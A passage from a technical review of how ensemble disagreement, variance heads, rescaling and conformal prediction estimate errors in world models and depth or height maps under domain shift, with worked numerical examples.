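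Each forecast here has one error and one disagreement value, whereas a depth map has an error and an uncertainty for every pixel, so the study cannot show whether disagreement is high in the right patches. The disagreement also covers the whole image, while the error concerns only the block. This mismatch matters because disagreement ranked errors in the features far better than errors in the block's position.

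Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, shows that a model's error across its features as a whole can differ greatly from its error in one part of them. In three models of a simulated running robot, the predicted effect of an action on the features as a whole pointed in nearly the same direction as the real effect. But the predicted change in the part that represented the robot's speed was almost unrelated to the real change and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

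### Loss of ranking over long forecasts

For one-step predictions on familiar data, disagreement had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the block error. Part of this came from the block's movement, since disagreement was higher when the block moved more, but the correlation was still 0.41 after controlling for the distance moved.

Planning requires longer forecasts, so a planner gives the model one real frame and a sequence of actions, and the model uses each prediction as input for the next. In this mode, the correlation between disagreement and error fell to 0.22 by step 15. Disagreement kept growing over all 50 steps, but this growth did not show which forecasts were worst. When Khan and Šiljak pooled all the steps, the step number alone ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. Starting from three real frames instead of one made no difference.

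### A slippery floor, a shove and a change of lighting

A planner that uses only its own predictions cannot detect that the floor has changed. Khan and Šiljak therefore tested changes using one-step forecasts made from three real frames. They ran 200 pairs of episodes with identical starting positions and actions, and changed the simulation partway through one episode of each pair. The table shows the average factor by which each quantity changed and the resulting growth ratio.

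| Change | Block error | Disagreement | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | 0.28 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | 0.74 |
| Shove of 80 pixels, first step | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Different lighting | × 1.04 | × 1.13 | 1.09 |

The factor for the shove was 1.00 because the shove came after the last input frame. The members received the same input as in the unchanged episode, so they had to give the same predictions. The result two steps later is more informative because the input frames then showed the displaced block. Disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its normal value.

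The lighting change did not alter the block's motion, so the 1.04-fold increase in measured error comes from the probe, which reads the relit images slightly differently. Disagreement still rose more than it did for any change in the physics. The rise was small, and in a check with only 30 episodes it was indistinguishable from the response to friction. This result is better evidence that a change in appearance can raise disagreement without raising the actual error than that lighting causes large false alarms.

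A disagreement threshold did worse than chance at detecting the slippery floor. It flagged 5% of unchanged episodes but only 2% of slippery ones. After the shove, it flagged 3%.

Differences in movement do not explain the fall on the slippery floor. The block moved almost twice as far there, which would normally raise disagreement. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement, disagreement was lower on the slippery floor in all five groups, at 0.55 to 0.86 times its normal value. Disagreement had also fallen steadily as friction increased, but the same check showed that this was mostly because the block moved less, so they did not count it as evidence.

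The probe is a weak point because its median error on real frames was 4.8 pixels, more than half the typical block error of 7.9 pixels. But the probe's error affects both episodes of a pair, and correcting for its bias raised the increase in block error on the slippery floor from a factor of 2.79 to 3.04.

### The predictors ignored the block's motion

Khan and Šiljak tested whether disagreement missed the slippery floor because the frozen features contain no trace of it. They trained a small classifier to tell slippery episodes from normal ones using the same three frames of features. Its AUROC was 0.77, so the features contain some evidence of the change, although the classifier may have relied on where the block ended up instead of how it moved. For the change in friction, the AUROC was only 0.60, compared with 0.88 for a classifier that used the raw images, so in that case the encoder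 had already discarded much of the evidence.

They then removed all motion from the input by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one. On the slippery floor, the block typically travels 46 pixels over three frames, so this removed the information needed to predict that it would keep sliding. The members' errors in the features rose by only 2% to 3%, and their disagreement by 5%. Replacing the earlier frames with frames from a different episode raised disagreement by 24% to 28%. The predictors therefore used what the earlier frames showed but made little use of how the block had moved between them.

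The reason is that the training data came only from the normal floor, where the block moves only while the pusher touches it. The current frame and the action almost determine the next frame there, so a network can predict well without learning to use the block's speed.

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that networks can fail to use information they receive. Its simulated objects look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. A network trained specifically to estimate stiffness from images and touch readings explained 78% of the variation in stiffness. A world model received the same inputs but did not have to predict touch, and a linear probe could recover nothing about stiffness from its internal features. When the model also had to predict touch, the probe explained 50% of the variation.

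However, a probe can mislead. Tan and colleagues also found that drag was hard to read from the model's features, yet the model's forecasts for gliding objects depended on drag at almost exactly the right rate. Changing the input and measuring the effect on the output, as Khan and Šiljak did, is therefore the better test of what information a network uses.

The study's main limitation is its ensemble, which had only three members, each trained for about 5% as many steps as the published DINO-WM predictor and with more than twice its error on held-out data. Better-trained members might disagree by different amounts. But disagreement fell on the slippery floor for every pair of members, and the published predictor also failed to account for the block's motion. The study covers one task, one encoder and a simulator without randomness, so it does not show how common the problem is.

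### Members cannot disagree about something none of them reads

The result illustrates a general argument. Say that a network reads some part of its input if changing that part changes its output. Let r(x) stand for everything in an input x that at least one member reads. Each member's prediction is then a function gₘ of r(x) alone, and the disagreement variance is

D(x) = (1/M) Σₘ [gₘ(r(x)) − ḡ(r(x))]²

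where ḡ is the average of the members' functions. Suppose a source input x and a target input x′ have the same r but different true values, y and y′. The prediction and the disagreement are then the same for both inputs, but the error changes from y − ḡ to y′ − ḡ. The disagreement has no way of reflecting that change.

The argument assumes that the members stay fixed after training, as they normally do, and that the correct output changes while everything the members use from the input stays the same. The second condition can hold because the input lacks the relevant information, as when a single photograph doesn't show how slippery a floor is, or because the members don't use information that is there, such as the block's motion. In practice, some of what they use nearly always changes too, so the argument describes a limiting case.

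That explanation predicts that disagreement stays flat, but disagreement fell, so there must be an additional cause. Disagreement falls if a shift produces more inputs on which the members agree. On the normal floor, a block stays still when the pusher isn't touching it, which is easy to predict. On the slippery floor, the block slides away from the pusher. A network that ignores motion cannot distinguish a frame of this sliding block from one of a stationary block, so all three members probably predict that the block will stay still.

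Khan and Šiljak describe the slippery floor as a concept shift and conclude that disagreement responds to unfamiliar inputs but not to a changed rule. This summary is useful if "inputs" means the data the ensemble members receive. A block sliding on its own is also unfamiliar, so for a network that took motion as input, the slippery floor would be partly a covariate shift, and disagreement might rise.

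The same argument applies to variance heads, since a predicted variance is also computed from the network's input. As in the earlier example of blank walls, a head can learn to predict large errors if inputs that look alike had different true values in training. But if every building with a certain look was 10 metres tall in the training data, training gives the head no signal to predict a large variance in a city where such buildings are 20 metres tall.

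Without further assumptions, any other signal computed only from inputs and predictions has the same limit. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this for classifiers in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knows the source data completely and the distribution of target inputs exactly can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if assumptions about the shift fix how inputs relate to outputs in the target. A pure covariate shift within the range of the source data meets this condition. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that more unlabeled target inputs do not help, because they provide information only about the inputs. The same reasoning applies to regression, since two target domains can contain identical images with different true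 depths. A robot has an advantage because it observes what happens after each step, a check that satellite maps usually lack.

### The argument applied to height and depth maps

*Enhancing Monocular Height Estimation from Aerial Images with Street-view Images* (2023) notes that two buildings of different heights can look very similar from above. Suppose five ensemble members predict 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 10.3 and 9.8 metres for a flat roof that is 10 metres high. Their disagreement is 0.19 metres and their average is exactly right. If a roof in another city looks the same but is 25 metres high, each member gives the same prediction as before, so the disagreement is still 0.19 metres but the error is 15 metres. The same happens with terrain that looks the same at a different height.

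Real images usually contain some clue to height, such as the length of a shadow, so whether the example applies depends on whether the ensemble members use that clue. This can be hard to judge for tall forests. In *Very high resolution canopy height maps from RGB imagery* (2023), predicted heights level off for trees above about 30 metres, perhaps because the images don't show which of these trees are taller. But the network in *High-resolution canopy height map in the Landes forest (France)* (2022) underestimated trees of 20 to 25 metres by 2.5 metres on average, and the paper attributes this mainly to an unbalanced range of heights in the training data. If that is right, the images contain the information and a network trained on more balanced data could use it.

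He, Wang and Hu (2018) tested the key premise directly for depth in *Learning Depth from Single Images with Deep Neural Network Embedding Focal Length*. They used 250 pairs of similar-looking photographs with focal lengths of 50 and 105 millimetres, where the true depths within each pair differed by at least 1 metre. In one pair the true depths differed by 2 metres, but a depth network's predictions differed by only 0.075 metres. One network failed on 224 of the pairs and another on 218.

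A digital zoom is an even cleaner test because it leaves every true depth unchanged. *Zoom In, Scale Out* shows that a photograph enlarged by a factor s is identical to an ordinary photograph of the same scene with every depth divided by s. At a zoom of 2, the enlarged image of a car 4.5 metres long matches an ordinary image of one 2.25 metres long and half as far away. A network could detect the car's odd proportions, but a flat wall facing the camera would show no such distortion.

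The study describes each model's response to zoom by an exponent α, where zooming by a factor s multiplies predicted depth by s^(−α). The correct value of α is 0, and a model that estimates distance purely from apparent size has an α of 1. The small version of Depth Anything V2 had an α of 0.95, so a threefold zoom reduced its predicted depths to about 35% of the original. Its typical relative error on the same points rose from 34% to 65%.

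This test did not include an ensemble, but we can roughly estimate the result by assuming that all members would respond alike. Their predictions would shrink to 35% of the original depths, and their disagreement in metres would shrink by the same proportion. Error rose by a factor of 1.94, so the growth ratio would be about 0.18, even lower than on the slippery floor. The assumption is plausible because even Depth Anything V2 models of different sizes responded similarly. Their exponents of 0.87, 0.81 and 0.72 correspond to depths of 38%, 41% and 45% of the original.

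### Weak responses to unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement does not always rise enough even when the inputs are clearly unfamiliar. Khan and Šiljak gave their predictors action sequences unlike those in training. By the tenth step, the block error was 2.6 times as large as with familiar actions, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. By step 50, disagreement was lower than with familiar actions.

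*Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles* (2021) provides direct evidence from dense maps. It tested networks that predict shading at each pixel, using photographs with 11 kinds of distortion absent from training, each at five strengths. The ensemble's average disagreement rose with the error at first but levelled off at about 0.15 while the error kept growing. These distortions change an image's appearance, and disagreement should respond best to that kind of shift. A threshold on disagreement could still have detected the distortions, but once disagreement levelled off, it no longer distinguished bad predictions from much worse ones.

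*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) examines networks that classify the phases of El Niño. In simulations of future climate, ensemble disagreement rose, revealing a harmful covariate shift, but the paper warns that disagreement is not designed to predict the resulting errors.

### Imagined states that look familiar

Disagreement can also miss errors in long forecasts when the predictions return to familiar states. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied recurrent world models, which keep an internal summary of past images and update it at each step. They trained five additional networks to predict the next internal state and used the networks' disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. For four simulated robot tasks, they ran 50-step forecasts and compared the predicted body positions with those the simulator produced from the same actions.

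The error in body position kept growing, even though disagreement stayed low throughout forecasts from familiar starting states. In forecasts from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the same level. Berger and colleagues suggest that the model's forecasts drift towards internal states that were common in training, regardless of what the real robot would do. The five networks then receive familiar inputs and make similar predictions for the next step, although the overall forecast no longer matches reality. The models also predicted higher rewards than the actions earned, so a planner would have overestimated rewards while low disagreement wrongly indicated that the predictions were reliable.

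The familiar starting states provide the stronger evidence, because the team chose the unfamiliar ones for having the highest disagreement, so some decline was likely anyway. The team bases its account of the drift on two-dimensional plots of the internal states and describes it as an observation, not a definitive finding. In the study by Khan and Šiljak, disagreement instead kept growing over 50 steps, and only the ranking got worse. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and Nam), a related case study of a single driving model, found that imagined states gradually lose information about obstacles. A probe's AUC for detecting them fell from 0.85 to 0.71 over 15 steps.

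Vakalis tested disagreement on models much closer to those of Khan and Šiljak, using five predictors on one frozen DINOv2 encoder. The predictors forecast the features of a simulated running robot. When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, disagreement had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with the error in the features. When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Making either the starting situation or the later actions less familiar weakened the correlation. Because these correlations measure only ranking, they do not show whether disagreement rose overall for the random actions.

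Disagreement still correlated with error in two other families of world models, at 0.78 and 0.42, on test sets that included unfamiliar situations and actions. Those test sets mixed cases near the training data with cases far from it, so the difference between the two groups may account for part of the correlation. Vakalis also tried combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. This slightly improved the ranking of errors for the frozen-encoder models on which the formula was developed, but slightly worsened it in both of the other families.

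## Would more varied ensemble members fix the problem?

Making ensemble members more varied helps only if they then make different errors where they used to make the same one, because disagreement cannot reveal an error that all members share. Members can also become more varied in ways unrelated to their errors, which increases the estimated uncertainty without making it more informative.

### What members share

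A standard deep ensemble varies only the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Anything else that its members have in common can cause them all to make the same error.

| Ingredient | Usual practice | Error it can cause in all members |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Same | Errors on kinds of input that the examples leave out |
| Reference values | Same | Any bias in the measurements or the solver |
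| Architecture | Same | Patterns it cannot represent, or extrapolates wrongly |
| Loss function | Same | Poor accuracy wherever the loss gives errors little weight |
| Pretrained encoder | Often the same | Errors from information that the encoder discards |
| Starting weights | Different | None |
| Order of the data | Different | None |

Ensemble members trained with the same loss function may share a weakness. Yang, Kissas and Perdikaris (2022), in *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks using Randomized Priors*, trained a network to integrate functions whose sizes ranged from about 0.01 to 100. With the ordinary squared error, large functions dominated the loss. The average relative error was 3.1% for the smallest functions and 1.8% for the largest. In an ensemble trained with this loss, every member would probably have a higher relative error on small functions.

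The three predictors of Khan and Šiljak shared not only a frozen encoder but also their architecture, loss and optimiser.

### Useful variety and noise

In the earlier example, an ensemble of five has a shared error that triples from 1 to 3 metres under a domain shift, while the individual errors keep a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 metres to every member's predictions would increase variety. So would changing the members so that half of their squared shared error becomes individual, while each member remains as accurate as before.

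| Ensemble | Source error (m) | Source disagreement (m) | Target error (m) | Target disagreement (m) | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.02 | 0.50 | 3.01 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Noise added | 1.36 | 2.06 | 3.14 | 2.06 | 0.43 |
| Half the shared part made individual | 0.81 | 0.87 | 2.33 | 2.18 | 0.87 |

The noise makes the ensemble look less overconfident, but disagreement still does not respond to the shift. The growth ratio improves slightly only because the source error is worse. In the last row, disagreement rises almost as much as error.

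With reference values, one can tell the two kinds of variety apart. Noise increases the members' average squared error, by 4 square metres in this example, whereas useful variety leaves that average unchanged and makes the ensemble's mean more accurate.

A training setting can also determine how large the disagreement is. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves this for linear models that fit their training data exactly. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. Training then determines w₁ and leaves w₂ at its random starting value. If the starting values have a standard deviation of α, the members' predictions at x₂ = 3 have a standard deviation of 3α, which is 0.3 for α = 0.1 and 3 for α = 1. If the true w₂ is 2, the average of many members is wrong by about 6 for either value of α.

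Disagreement and error both grow in proportion to x₂ here, so disagreement has the right pattern. But its size depends on α, which is unrelated to the truth. Real networks are not linear, and the paper places practical ensembles between this case and the opposite one, where all members learn the same solution and disagreement collapses.

### The study of 46,000 neural operators

*Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* measured how much the random initialization and the choice of training data each contribute to variation between trained networks. The study trained about 46,000 networks with four architectures on two problems, which were turning a polynomial u into 0.5 du/dx + 2u² and solving the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how a mixture separates. Training and test functions came from the same distribution, so the study did not test domain shift.

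For the polynomials, the team trained a network from each of 15 random starts on each of 50 training sets of 250 functions, which gave 750 networks for every architecture and output grid. They then compared the average error for each random start with the average error for each training set.

On evenly spaced grids, the random start usually explained most of the variation in overall error. For Fourier neural operators, which process a field as a sum of waves, it explained more than 80% on the Allen–Cahn equation. The choice of training set had only a small effect on the polynomials. One exception was the ordinary DeepONet, an older architecture, for which more than 60% of the variation on the Allen–Cahn equation came from neither factor alone. These percentages describe variation in the networks' accuracy, which doesn't show how much their predictions differed, because two networks with equally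 large errors can err in opposite directions.

The team also tested whether the 15 networks trained on one training set could represent all 750, by using them to estimate the error level that 80% of networks stay below. For overall error, the estimate was usually within 10% of the correct value when the grid had at least 75 points. For single test functions, it was often much further off. The table gives results for a grid of 125 points.

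| Architecture | Test functions with an estimate off by more than 10% | Off by more than 30% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepONet | 64.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepONet with a polynomial component | 64.5% | 15.4% |
| Kernel neural operator | 44.5% | 2.1% |
| Fourier neural operator | 11.1% | 0.3% |

The difference arises because each training set suits some test functions better than others. Suppose networks trained on set A have an error of 2% on one function and 4% on another, and networks trained on set B have the reverse. The average error is 3% with either set, so an ensemble trained on A estimates overall error correctly. But all its members do unusually well on the first function, and more random starts would not show that the training set is the reason.

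The test favored the ensembles because the team calculated these estimates from the networks' actual errors. Someone using an ensemble on a new input can see only how much its members disagree. But a 10% mistake in estimating the error matters little when the error is tiny, as it was for the Fourier operators.

Varying the data can also remove a shared error instead of exposing it. With only ten evenly spaced output points per function, every network lacked information about the same gaps. When each function had its own random points, the errors of the kernel operator and the polynomial DeepONet fell by almost a factor of ten, and the networks became more consistent with each other.

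### DiverseNO

Mouli and colleagues designed DiverseNO to get the variety of an ensemble from one network. It is a Fourier neural operator with ten output heads that share all the layers before the last. Each head makes its own prediction from the same internal features, and the spread of the ten predictions is the uncertainty estimate.

Heads that learn from the same features and the same data tend to become alike, so the training loss contains a term that pushes them apart:

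L = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σₘ ‖ûₘ⁽ⁱ⁾ − u⁽ⁱ⁾‖² / ‖u⁽ⁱ⁾‖² − λ · [2/(M(M − 1))] Σ ‖θₘ − θₖ‖²

Here N is the number of training examples and M is the number of heads. The correct field for example i is u⁽ⁱ⁾, and head m, which has weights θₘ, predicts ûₘ⁽ⁱ⁾. The last sum runs over all pairs of heads. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards a large average distance between the heads' weights.

To see why this can produce useful variety, write the shared features of an input x as z(x) and ignore constant terms. Two heads then differ by

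(θₘ − θₖ) · z(x)

All heads must fit the training data, so this product stays small on familiar inputs. The weights can still differ greatly in directions that the features rarely take during training, and the heads disagree when an unfamiliar input moves the features in one of those directions. But if the shared layers give an unfamiliar input features similar to those seen in training, the heads agree even if they are all wrong.

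Mouli and colleagues used the largest penalty strength, λ, that kept mean squared error on familiar validation data within 10% of the lowest achieved, a threshold they call arbitrary. Choosing λ for the lowest error on familiar data would have meant using no penalty, because the penalty cannot improve the fit.

The table compares DiverseNO with a full ensemble of ten networks. As before, an n-MeRCI of zero means that uncertainty is proportional to error.

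| Equation and test range | n-MeRCI, ensemble | n-MeRCI, DiverseNO | Error, ensemble | Error, DiverseNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, k from 1 to 5 (training range) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| Heat, k from 7 to 8 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Porous medium, exponent from 2 to 3 (training range) | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.0007 | 0.0013 |
| Porous medium, exponent from 1 to 2 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.035 | 0.033 |
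| Porous medium, exponent from 4 to 5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.028 | 0.033 |

Outside the training range, DiverseNO did about as well as the ensemble while using much less computation. Compared with an ensemble limited to a similar number of arithmetic operations, which has to use much smaller networks, its mean squared error was 49% to 80% lower and its n-MeRCI was comparable.

Without the penalty, DiverseNO's n-MeRCI on the heat equation was far worse than the full ensemble's, and a λ of about 10 closed the gap. The ten heads that Landgraf and colleagues attached to a depth model had no such penalty, so their weak results on household objects are not evidence against DiverseNO. Mouli and colleagues also tried pushing apart the heads' gradients, and pushing apart their predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which requires having such inputs during training. Both worked less well and were more sensitive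 to the strength of the penalty.

Like α in the linear example, λ affects the size of the disagreement, and n-MeRCI ignores that size. On the heat equation, DiverseNO's calibration error rose from 0.13 in the training range to 0.36 for k between 7 and 8, and the ensemble's rose almost identically. For porous medium exponents from 1 to 2, DiverseNO's average negative log-likelihood was worse than the ensemble's, although both varied a lot between repetitions. The tests used simple equations in which a single number changed, so they do not show whether ten heads would disagree about the scale of an unfamiliar photograph.

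### Random prior functions

Yang and colleagues add variety by giving each member a second network that never learns. The member's prediction is

f̂(x) = f(x) + β g(x)

where f is the trainable network, g has the same architecture but keeps its random starting weights, and β sets the strength of g. During training, f learns to cancel the random contribution of g wherever there are data. Elsewhere the cancellation fails and the members' different random functions show up as disagreement. This still works when training would lead all ordinary members to the same solution.

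Yang and colleagues applied the idea to DeepONets, adding a random network to each of the two parts of the architecture, and trained 512 members together on one graphics processor in about six hours. On the integration problem, the largest relative error in the test set fell from 27% with one member to 8% with four and 4.4% with 32, but was 5.0% with 512. This is roughly what you would expect if averaging had removed the errors specific to each member and left the ones they shared.

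There is little evidence that random priors help under a domain shift. In a test with a reaction–diffusion equation, the function with the largest error, 5.5%, was unlike most of the training functions and had much higher uncertainty than the others shown, but this is a single example. The test compared the method with a single network rather than an ordinary ensemble, and the ensemble members also trained on different output points, so the contribution of the random priors is unknown. Yang and colleagues also divide both error and uncertainty by the size of the true function, which can by itself make the two look related.

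In principle, random priors could help where trained members ignore information in their input, as with the sliding block, because an untrained network still responds to that information, but they cannot help where the input lacks it. β, like α, sets the size of the disagreement far from the data, so the size is right only if the true function varies about as much as the random prior functions.

### Different data, architectures and encoders

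Training members on different parts of the data is another option. Salesses, Sainvitu and Benamara (2026), in *Neural Field Ensembles for Aerodynamic Surface Prediction*, won a competition to predict pressure and friction on an aircraft this way. They divided 312 simulations into five parts, trained several networks for each training-validation split, and averaged the 20 best. If each network trained on four of the five parts, two networks from different splits still shared three quarters of their training data. All the simulations also used the same turbulence model, so the networks would share any error in it. The competition scored accuracy, so the result does not show whether the networks disagreed where they were wrong.

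Training members on smaller subsets of the data makes them more different but also less accurate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse results from resampling, and *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) cites several later studies in which resampling harmed deep ensembles. Poggi and colleagues trained each member of their single-camera depth ensemble on a quarter of the images, and much of the variation between members was probably noise from arbitrary differences in scale.

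Using different architectures can turn some shared error into disagreement, but the 11 depth models in *What the Averages Hide* still shared much of their scale error. Ten of them used encoders from the same family, so models with more varied encoders might have disagreed more, unless the photographs themselves were misleading about size.

Training several large models from scratch is too expensive, so ensembles built on pretrained models tend to share more between members. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, 2026) splits each weight matrix into a set of directions and the strength of each direction. All members share the directions and learn only their own strengths. This method adds less than 1% to the parameter count and performed about as well as an explicit ensemble. But the members can only reweight directions fixed by pretraining,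 so they still share errors that come from those directions.

### The case for a larger single model

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that diversity adds little that a larger single network could not provide. Their experiments used image classifiers, which output a probability for each class. For such classifiers, an ensemble's uncertainty combines the disagreement between members with their average uncertainty, much like total variance.

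Abe and colleagues found higher disagreement on shifted images, as expected. But when they compared familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same, differing by at most a few percentage points across 13 ensembles. Disagreement had risen because the individual networks had become less certain, a change that a single network can also show.

They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network of similar accuracy. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network improved on a single small network. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones, so disagreement mostly indicated where a larger network would do better. Mixing architectures did not help either, since those ensembles were no more accurate on shifted images than expected from their accuracy on familiar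 ones.

The link between disagreement and average uncertainty may be weaker in regression than in classification, because a classifier's probabilities determine both, while a regression network with a variance head predicts the mean and the variance separately. For example, five members can predict depths 2 metres apart while each predicting a tiny variance. Disagreement was also a more reliable indicator of error than predicted variance in the atomistic study and on the heat equation, so it contained information there that predicted variance did not.

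The only regression example in the paper by Abe and colleagues is a small one that uses a Gaussian process, not an ensemble. They fitted it to 25 points between 0 and 5 and tested it between −5 and 0. Its uncertainty about the function was higher outside the range of the training data, even at points with the same noise level. They had hoped to find this behaviour in deep ensembles, but the example does not test whether regression ensembles have it.

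Dern and colleagues extended the argument about larger models to regression. They studied models whose hidden units are random and fixed, so training changes only the final weights. If such a model has more units than training examples, it can fit the data exactly. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many of these models equals one infinitely wide model at every input. The disagreement variance is therefore the expected squared difference between a small model and the infinitely wide one, and the shared error is the infinitely wide model's error.

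If the random features are Gaussian, the disagreement variance is

d² = r²(x) · C / (D − n − 1)

where r²(x) is the variance that a Gaussian process would give at input x, C does not depend on x, D is the number of units and n is the number of training examples. Disagreement then has a sensible pattern, because r² is larger far from the data. But its size depends on the width of the models. With 100 training examples, going from 200 units to 1,100 makes the standard deviation about 3.2 times smaller, although the average of a very large ensemble stays the same. For ReLU units, a type common in neural networks, Dern and colleagues found that even the pattern could differ substantially from the Gaussian process variance.

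Their experiments with real neural networks on house prices showed that ensembles and single networks with the same total number of parameters were about equally accurate. This supports the accuracy part of Abe and colleagues' argument in regression, but the part about uncertainty is harder to transfer. A larger classifier still outputs probabilities, while a larger regression network trained on squared error outputs only a prediction. To replace the ensemble as a source of uncertainty, it would need something like a variance head, which has its own problems under domain shift.

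Mouli and colleagues did not compare their ensemble with a single network of the same total size. A direct test for dense regression would give such a network a variance head and apply both it and the ensemble to maps from a new domain. One could then check whether pixels with the same predicted variance have larger errors where the ensemble members disagree more.

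## How can the signals be corrected, supplemented and checked before use?

Someone who receives a trained network usually can't change its ensemble, but they can still correct the size of the predicted standard deviations, add signals from other sources, and test the result before relying on it.

### Rescaling the stated deviations

The simplest correction multiplies every stated standard deviation by one factor, s. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) proposed this for networks with a variance head. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, extended it to total variance. For Gaussian errors, the best factor is

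s = √[ (1/m) Σᵢ (eᵢ/σᵢ)² ]

where m is the number of held-out examples. This is the z-RMS on the held-out data, so if errors are typically three times the stated deviations, s is 3.

Laves and colleagues tested the method on four medical tasks, including estimating bone age from hand scans and locating surgical instruments in video. Their dropout networks systematically underestimated their errors, and the single factor reliably corrected this. A small neural network used as the correction tended to overfit the calibration data. They also warn that a flexible enough correction can make any uncertainty estimate look calibrated, even one unrelated to the error.

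*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* notes that a single factor also has the advantage of setting no upper limit on the deviations. The rising curve in the atomistic study did set one, and it made calibration worse at high energies.

The held-out data should resemble the intended use as closely as possible. *From Pixels to Newtons* (2026) estimates forces in patients' joints from video. For each patient, it fits one factor for each of three directions, using only the errors on other patients.

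However, no constant factor can correct a growth ratio below one. In the earlier example, a shift doubles the error from 2 to 4 metres, while the stated deviation rises only from 1.0 to 1.2 metres. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals, assuming Gaussian errors.

| Data used to fit the factor | Factor | Source deviation (m) | Source coverage | Target deviation (m) | Target coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
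| Source | 2.00 | 2.0 | 95% | 2.4 | 76% |
| Target | 3.33 | 3.3 | 99.9% | 4.0 | 95% |
| Both equally | 2.75 | 2.7 | 99% | 3.3 | 89% |

The growth ratio is 0.6 in every row, so each factor gives intervals of the wrong width in at least one of the two domains. The correction fitted on fastbacks worked on estate cars only because disagreement, averaged over pressure and friction, had grown nearly as fast as error.

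Classifiers show the same problem with temperature scaling, which adjusts all their probabilities with one number. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, a temperature fitted on clear images barely changed one model's calibration error under heavy cloud, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections fitted after training could make calibration worse when the shift was severe.

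Rescaling can still help after a shift. In *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (2026), recalibration substantially improved the uncertainty estimates of dropout networks that predicted blood pressure from optical pulse signals. The gains were generally largest on the more difficult external datasets. Rescaling can help even when the growth ratio is below one. If errors are five times the stated deviations on the source and ten times on the target, multiplying the stated deviations by five leaves the target errors twice as large as stated.

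### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces intervals with guaranteed coverage without assuming that errors are Gaussian. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple version that works with any trained network. For example, if the 90th smallest absolute error on 99 labelled examples held out from training is 4 metres, the 90% interval for a new example is the network's prediction plus or minus 4 metres.

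The guarantee assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old examples and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. A domain shift breaks this assumption because target errors may be larger than source errors.

To use a variance map, one sorts the ratios |eᵢ|/σᵢ instead. If the 90th smallest ratio is q, the interval is the prediction plus or minus qσ. This rescales σ by a constant, so it has the same limitation when the growth ratio is below one.

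The guarantee also holds only on average over all examples. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, warns that neighbouring locations are not exchangeable and that coverage can be right on average but very poor in particular places. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that no method can guarantee coverage at every input for every possible distribution while keeping the average interval length finite.

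#### Weighting for a covariate shift

Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee under a covariate shift. Each calibration error gets a weight equal to the density ratio

w(x) = density of x in the target / density of x in the source

so inputs that are more common in the target count for more. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, illustrates this with two groups whose frequencies change.

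Suppose a calibration set has 900 pixels of short forest with errors below 5 metres, and 100 pixels of tall forest with errors spread evenly between 5 and 15 metres. The unweighted 90% interval is ±5 metres. If half of the target is tall forest, this interval covers only 50% of target pixels. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for short forest and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for tall forest, so each tall-forest error counts nine times as much as a short-forest error. The weighted interval is about ±13 metres and covers 90% of target pixels, but it covers all of the short forest and only 80% of the tall forest, because the guarantee still applies only to average coverage across the target.

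Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative. Its effective sample size, commonly calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², is 360 for these 1,000 pixels.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from wing sections, each described by five numbers. They resampled the test data to create a known shift and repeated the experiment 5,000 times.

| Test data and method | Average coverage of 90% intervals |
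|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary conformal | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary conformal | 82.2% |
| Shift, exact weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

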